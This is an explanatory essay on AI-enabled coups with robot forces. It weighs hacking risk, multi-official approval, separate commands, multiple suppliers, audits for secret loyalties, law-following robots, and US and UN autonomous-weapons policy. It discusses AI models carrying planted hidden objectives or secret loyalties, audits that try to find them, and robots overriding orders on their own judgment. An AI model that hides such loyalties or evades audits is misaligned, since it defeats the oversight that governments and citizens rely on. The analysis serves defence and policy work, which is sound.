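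A robot force is also harder to seize if it runs on many different AI systems. Davidson told AXRP that a real military would have hundreds, controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. He thinks it might be very hard for anyone, even the company whose AI designed them, to be sure of controlling them all. Armies also take security seriously, and people or other AI systems might notice flaws in the designs. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by any route, not just hacking, at about 10%, a number he called "very made up".

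These are good reasons to doubt that one attack could take over a whole army, but a coup might need only a tenth of it. Machines that seem unrelated may also share software. A drone and a walking robot from rival makers may both run Linux, for example, and a serious flaw in Linux could affect both.

The most hopeful objection is that defenders can use AI to find the flaws first. Forethought recommends using the strongest hacking models to secure critical systems before anyone deploys those models widely, with several people monitoring their use. Anthropic's programme roughly follows this plan, and by June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The curl result is also encouraging because it suggests that repeated checking of a program may eventually leave few flaws for a better model to find.

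Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and repairing them now takes longer than finding them. Repairs are especially slow for robots. Suppose an army needs 12 months to test and install a repair on all its robots, and gets a new hacking model nine months after a potential attacker does. The robots remain exposed for 21 months. If the army gets the model on the same day as the attacker, they are exposed for 12 months. Cutting the repair time to three months would help just as much, because the robots would be exposed for only 12 months even if the army got the model nine months late.

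Repairs do nothing about insiders, who may not need a flaw.

### Would hackable robots restrain a tyrant?

A dictator might be foolish to rely on robot guards if intruders can take them over. Human guards sometimes betray a ruler, but an intruder might turn an entire robot guard against him in one night. Little appears to have been published on whether this danger would deter rulers from using robots, and no robot-backed dictatorship exists to study.

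Suppose a ruler thinks that in a given year, human guards have a 5% chance of abandoning him and robots have a 10% chance of being taken over by a hacker. He would be safer with the humans, who can refuse his orders. Or he might use robots but keep some soldiers to guard their control room, and he would still depend on those soldiers. The risk of hacking could therefore preserve part of the old limit on his power, which is his dependence on people who can refuse to obey.

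This restraint would be weak. If better security cut the robots' risk from 10% to 2%, the ruler would have a reason to replace his guards with robots. He might also be wrong about the risk, since makers often do not know about the flaws in their own robots. And if a rival country was building a robot army, he might decide that waiting was too dangerous.

Even while the danger of hacking lasts, it does not restrain a ruler in the same way as the danger that soldiers will refuse orders. Soldiers are most likely to refuse the worst orders, whereas the risk of hacking depends mostly on the robots' flaws and the attackers' skill. Cruelty might give more people a motive to attack, but a ruler who treated his citizens well would still have to fear foreign hackers and ambitious generals. The risk of hacking therefore gives him a reason not to buy robots, but much less reason to use them gently once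 he has them.

Hacking also gives more power to strong states than to citizens. The states with the best AI models are the most likely to be able to break into a well-defended robot force. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) predicts that the two AI superpowers, the United States and China, will stay ahead of other countries. Either might be able to threaten a smaller country's ruler with the loss of his robots, but it could use that threat to get a military base or a trade deal and leave him in office. The superpowers' own rulers would have much less to fear.

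Protesters would mostly have to use freely available AI models, or commercial ones with safeguards against hacking. Some could still jam a radio link or stop a few police robots, which might matter on the day of a demonstration. But this would not bring down a government that could send more robots the next morning. Leaving robots insecure would be a poor way to guard against tyranny, because generals and foreign governments with better tools could also exploit any flaw that dissidents could use.

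## How could control over robot forces be divided?

Making sure that no single person, company or intruder can command enough robots to seize power is a better safeguard than leaving robots insecure. Most of the proposals below appear in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Each blocks only some routes to power.

| Proposal | Route to power it blocks | Who could remove it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
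| Several officials approve major orders | One commander giving an illegal order | Whoever appoints the officials or controls the robots' software | Delay |
| Separate commands | One commander using the whole force | The head of state, by reorganising the army | Poor coordination |
| Several suppliers | One company's secret loyalty, or one flaw that opens every robot | The officials who buy the robots | Higher prices and incompatible equipment |
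| Outside audits | Secret loyalties | The company, by restricting access | Slower releases |
| Robots that refuse unlawful orders | Illegal orders from anyone | Whoever trains the model or signs its updates | Wrongful refusals |
| Oversight by legislatures and courts | A slow, visible build-up of control | A ruler who controls the majority or ignores judges | Slow decisions |

### Several approvals for one order

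Forethought suggests that orders to military AI systems should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Engineers can build this into the robots by giving each official a separate signing key and programming the robots to ignore a major order unless enough officials have signed it.

The number of signatures required to approve an order matters a great deal. Suppose each official, independently of the others, has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 90% chance of being reachable in time to approve a lawful one.

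| Who must approve | Chance that an illegal order goes through | Chance that a lawful order goes through in time |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring any three of five officials to approve an order prevents more illegal orders than relying on one official, and it blocks fewer lawful ones because the army can act without two of the five. Requiring all five almost rules out illegal orders but blocks about 40% of lawful ones.

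The calculation fails if one person chooses all five officials for their loyalty, because those officials will tend to approve the same illegal orders. Officials from different institutions would be more independent. Software updates need the same number of approvals as orders, since an update could remove the approval requirement.

Even a short delay is too long when a missile is approaching, so the rule would have to cover large decisions, such as moving hundreds of robots into a city, and leave routine defence to local commanders. Plotters could still get approval for an exercise in the capital and then use the robots for something else.

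The power to stop the robots is also hard to divide. If any one official can halt them, one who is plotting a coup can shut down the robots defending the government while other troops take over. Requiring three approvals makes this harder, but the robots may do a lot of harm while the officials confer.

### Separate commands, and why a small force can be enough

Forethought also recommends that nobody direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That number is hard to estimate. In April 1980, fewer than 20 soldiers led by Samuel Doe, a master sergeant, broke into the mansion of Liberia's president, William Tolbert, killed him and took over the country. They were a tiny part of the army, but the rest of it did not restore Tolbert's government.

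Singh's account of coups as coordination games helps explain why dividing a robot force among ten commanders gives little protection if nine of them wait to see who wins. The commanders need the authority to intervene without an order from the president, who may be dead or may be leading the coup. But a commander with that authority could also invent a coup as an excuse to attack a rival.

Rulers have long divided their human forces for this reason. Saudi Arabia, for example, keeps a national guard separate from its army. This mainly protects the ruler from the generals, and does much less to protect the country from its ruler if all the commanders still answer to him.

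The Pentagon wants to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge of the project wrote on 30 November that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. A separate office created in June already integrates nearly all the department's programmes for unmanned systems, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*.

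This does not necessarily put every armed robot under one officer. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each military service will set up its own component of the command. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft for a similar command. That command would train and equip robot forces but use them in operations through the existing commands. It would therefore have more influence over the robots' software and training than over where they fight.

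Bringing the forces together has military advantages. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and manages them through shared software called Delta. In the United States, each service is building its own such system, and drone makers' control software works only with their own products. CSIS wants one system that can connect any drone, so that an Army drone that spots a target could direct a Navy weapon that is closer.

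CSIS also argues that the government should own this system, partly so that a chief executive's decisions cannot disrupt it. Government ownership would reduce companies' power, but anyone who took over the system could command every unit connected to it. A military could get much of the benefit by sharing information between units while letting only a unit's own commander authorise its robots to move or fire. In the CSIS example, the Navy weapon would then have to wait for a Navy officer to authorise it, and the target might escape.

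### Four suppliers instead of one

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one supplier's robots. An army can buy all its robots from one supplier, or a quarter of them from each of four suppliers whose weaknesses are independent.

| Share of the force the attacker commands | One supplier | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 10% | 34% |
| At least half | 10% | 5% |
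| At least three quarters | 10% | 0.4% |
| All of it | 10% | 0.01% |

To command at least three quarters of the robots, the attacker has to break into three or four suppliers' robots. The chance of exactly three is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.36%, and the chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, for a total of about 0.4%. The chance of breaking into at least one supplier's robots is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

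Whether four suppliers are safer therefore depends on how many robots a coup needs. If it needs three quarters of the force, the risk falls from 10% to 0.4%. If a quarter is enough, as the Liberian example suggests it might be, the risk more than triples. Buying from several suppliers works best when the loyal robots can quickly stop the others.

The calculation also assumes that the suppliers share no weakness an attacker could exploit. Suppose the risk for each supplier is still 10%, but this now includes a 2% chance that the attacker finds a flaw in software all four use. The chance that the attacker commands at least three quarters of the robots rises from 0.4% to about 2.2%. It cannot fall below 2%, however many suppliers the army adds, because the shared flaw gives the attacker control of all their robots at once.

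Suppliers that write their software separately can still share a weakness if they all use the same AI model to design their robots, because that model may put the same mistake or secret loyalty into all of their products. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems. If one project is far ahead, armies would have to accept worse robots designed with the others' AI.

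American policy already favours using several suppliers, though mainly to get better technology and avoid dependence on one company. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's 5 June policy on AI in national security, directs agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors and to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

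These controls would make it harder for a company to turn an army's robots against the government, but they would also prevent a company from stopping an illegal use of its AI. Forethought counts on contract terms as a safeguard because a government cannot change them on its own. But NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Mondaq interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This aim is not explicit in the memorandum, but the interpretation is plausible because the memorandum came a few months after the dispute with Anthropic. An army could then have four suppliers and still have none able to object to how it uses their AI.

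### Audits for secret loyalties

Ordinary testing can miss a secret loyalty, so Forethought proposes alignment audits, in which investigators look directly for hidden objectives. They would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also to the training code, its change history, and the logs. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot in these records than in the finished robot.

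*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) suggests that auditors' access to a model makes a big difference to what they can find. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

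The experiment had only four teams, and the hidden objective was not loyalty to a person. The researchers wanted to learn how well auditing works, whereas a company leader planning a coup would want it to fail and might have better AI than the auditors. The experiment is a good reason to give auditors full access, but it is weak evidence that they would catch such a leader.

Forethought prefers independent auditors. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests giving full access to an internal team and partial access to outsiders. This compromise is weaker because the internal team may have to investigate its own boss.

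An audit also covers only the version the auditors examined, so the army has to check that its robots run exactly that version, and it needs at least a partial new audit after each update. In a war, commanders may want an update within days, and a careful audit could take longer. Giving more people access to the model gives spies more opportunities to steal it.

### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

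An audit for hidden loyalties would not stop a robot from openly obeying a leader's illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. Otherwise, the paper warns, governments could have "AI henchmen" that commit crimes for their leaders.

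Older proposals of this kind required engineers to translate laws into computer code, which is feasible for a speed limit but very hard for a constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws as they are written. They also propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, which would not have to give them the rights of a person.

Their paper is mainly about agents that do computer work. An agent that handles documents can often pause and consult a lawyer, but a robot facing a crowd may have only seconds to decide.

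A harder problem is who decides what the law is. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders robots to close the parliament. The highest court rules that the declaration is void, and the president replies that the court has no authority over emergencies. The robots' designers have at least three options:

- **The robots follow the court.** They then need a secure way to confirm that a ruling is real, and a ruler who fills the court with supporters gains the robots too.
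- **The robots refuse any disputed order.** This would keep the parliament open, but an enemy could paralyse the army by forging a ruling or provoking a real dispute.
- **The robots decide for themselves.** The company or agency that trained the model would then strongly influence the outcome of the crisis. Human soldiers would reach different conclusions, and some would refuse, but robots with the same model would probably all do the same thing.

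A narrower rule may be more workable. Robots could require approval from several institutions before using force inside their own country against the legislature, the courts or unarmed crowds, and otherwise follow the normal chain of command. A legal dispute in the capital would then not stop them from defending the border. The rule would still depend on robots recognising when it applies, and plotters could try to convince them that a crowd was armed.

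Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. A ruler with a parliamentary majority could also change the law before giving the order.

NSPM-11 requires military AI to operate lawfully, but it makes commanders responsible for this and does not call for models that refuse their orders.

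### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It applies especially to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not ban such weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to control each attack.

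Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces can use it. Two of the officials are the same both times. This resembles the multi-person approval that Forethought recommends, but the officials approve a type of weapon, not an order to use it. They also all work in the same department, so they are not very independent of one another. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and plotters could probably use an emergency to justify a waiver.

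The directive leaves out unarmed robots, although a few hundred of them could block the roads around a parliament. According to CSIS, another gap is that officials still tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile that carries out the attack, not to the software that chooses targets and directs many weapons at once. That software would be the most valuable part for someone trying to seize power.

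Outsiders can't easily tell how well the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were under review.

Congress has since required the defence secretary to tell its defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons. Under a newer law, the committees must also be told about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it will last, according to AGORA. These rules give the committees time to cut funding if a president slowly builds a force loyal to himself, but they would not help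 against a sudden coup, which could be over in three days.

Courts have a similar weakness. A judge can forbid the use of robots against protesters, but someone has to enforce the ruling, and by then the police may be robots under the president's command. Courts and legislatures are therefore most useful before the robots enter service, when they can still require the other safeguards.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the current review process into law. As Liang explains, it would also require that:

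- human operators can supervise these weapons, intervene and switch to manual control
- the weapons keep records of how they selected their targets
- the Pentagon keeps a database of failures and near misses
- AI never makes the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The House version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. The Senate's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the final law. They would make it easier to find out afterwards who used a robot and why, but they do not limit how many robots one person may command.

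### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. They agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

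JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most others support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favor of a binding agreement halfway through the conference. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including some of the largest makers of these weapons.

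Even a strong agreement under this convention would do little to prevent a government from using robots against its own citizens. The convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances, so it would usually not apply to a robot that fired on a demonstration.

### Armed police robots

Directive 3000.09 covers the American military but not police departments. Rules on armed police robots in the United States have come mostly from states and cities. North Dakota, for example, banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less-lethal ones.

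A California law passed in 2021 requires local police to get their policy on military equipment, including remotely controlled ground robots, approved by elected officials in a public meeting. In a vote required by this law, San Francisco's supervisors decided on 29 November 2022 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, as Dallas police had done in 2016. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later.

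The California law worked because residents learned of the plan before any robot had a weapon. But the same elected officials can approve armed robots at a later meeting. The law also does not stop police from buying robots for observation, and a later policy or software update could give some of those robots a new use.
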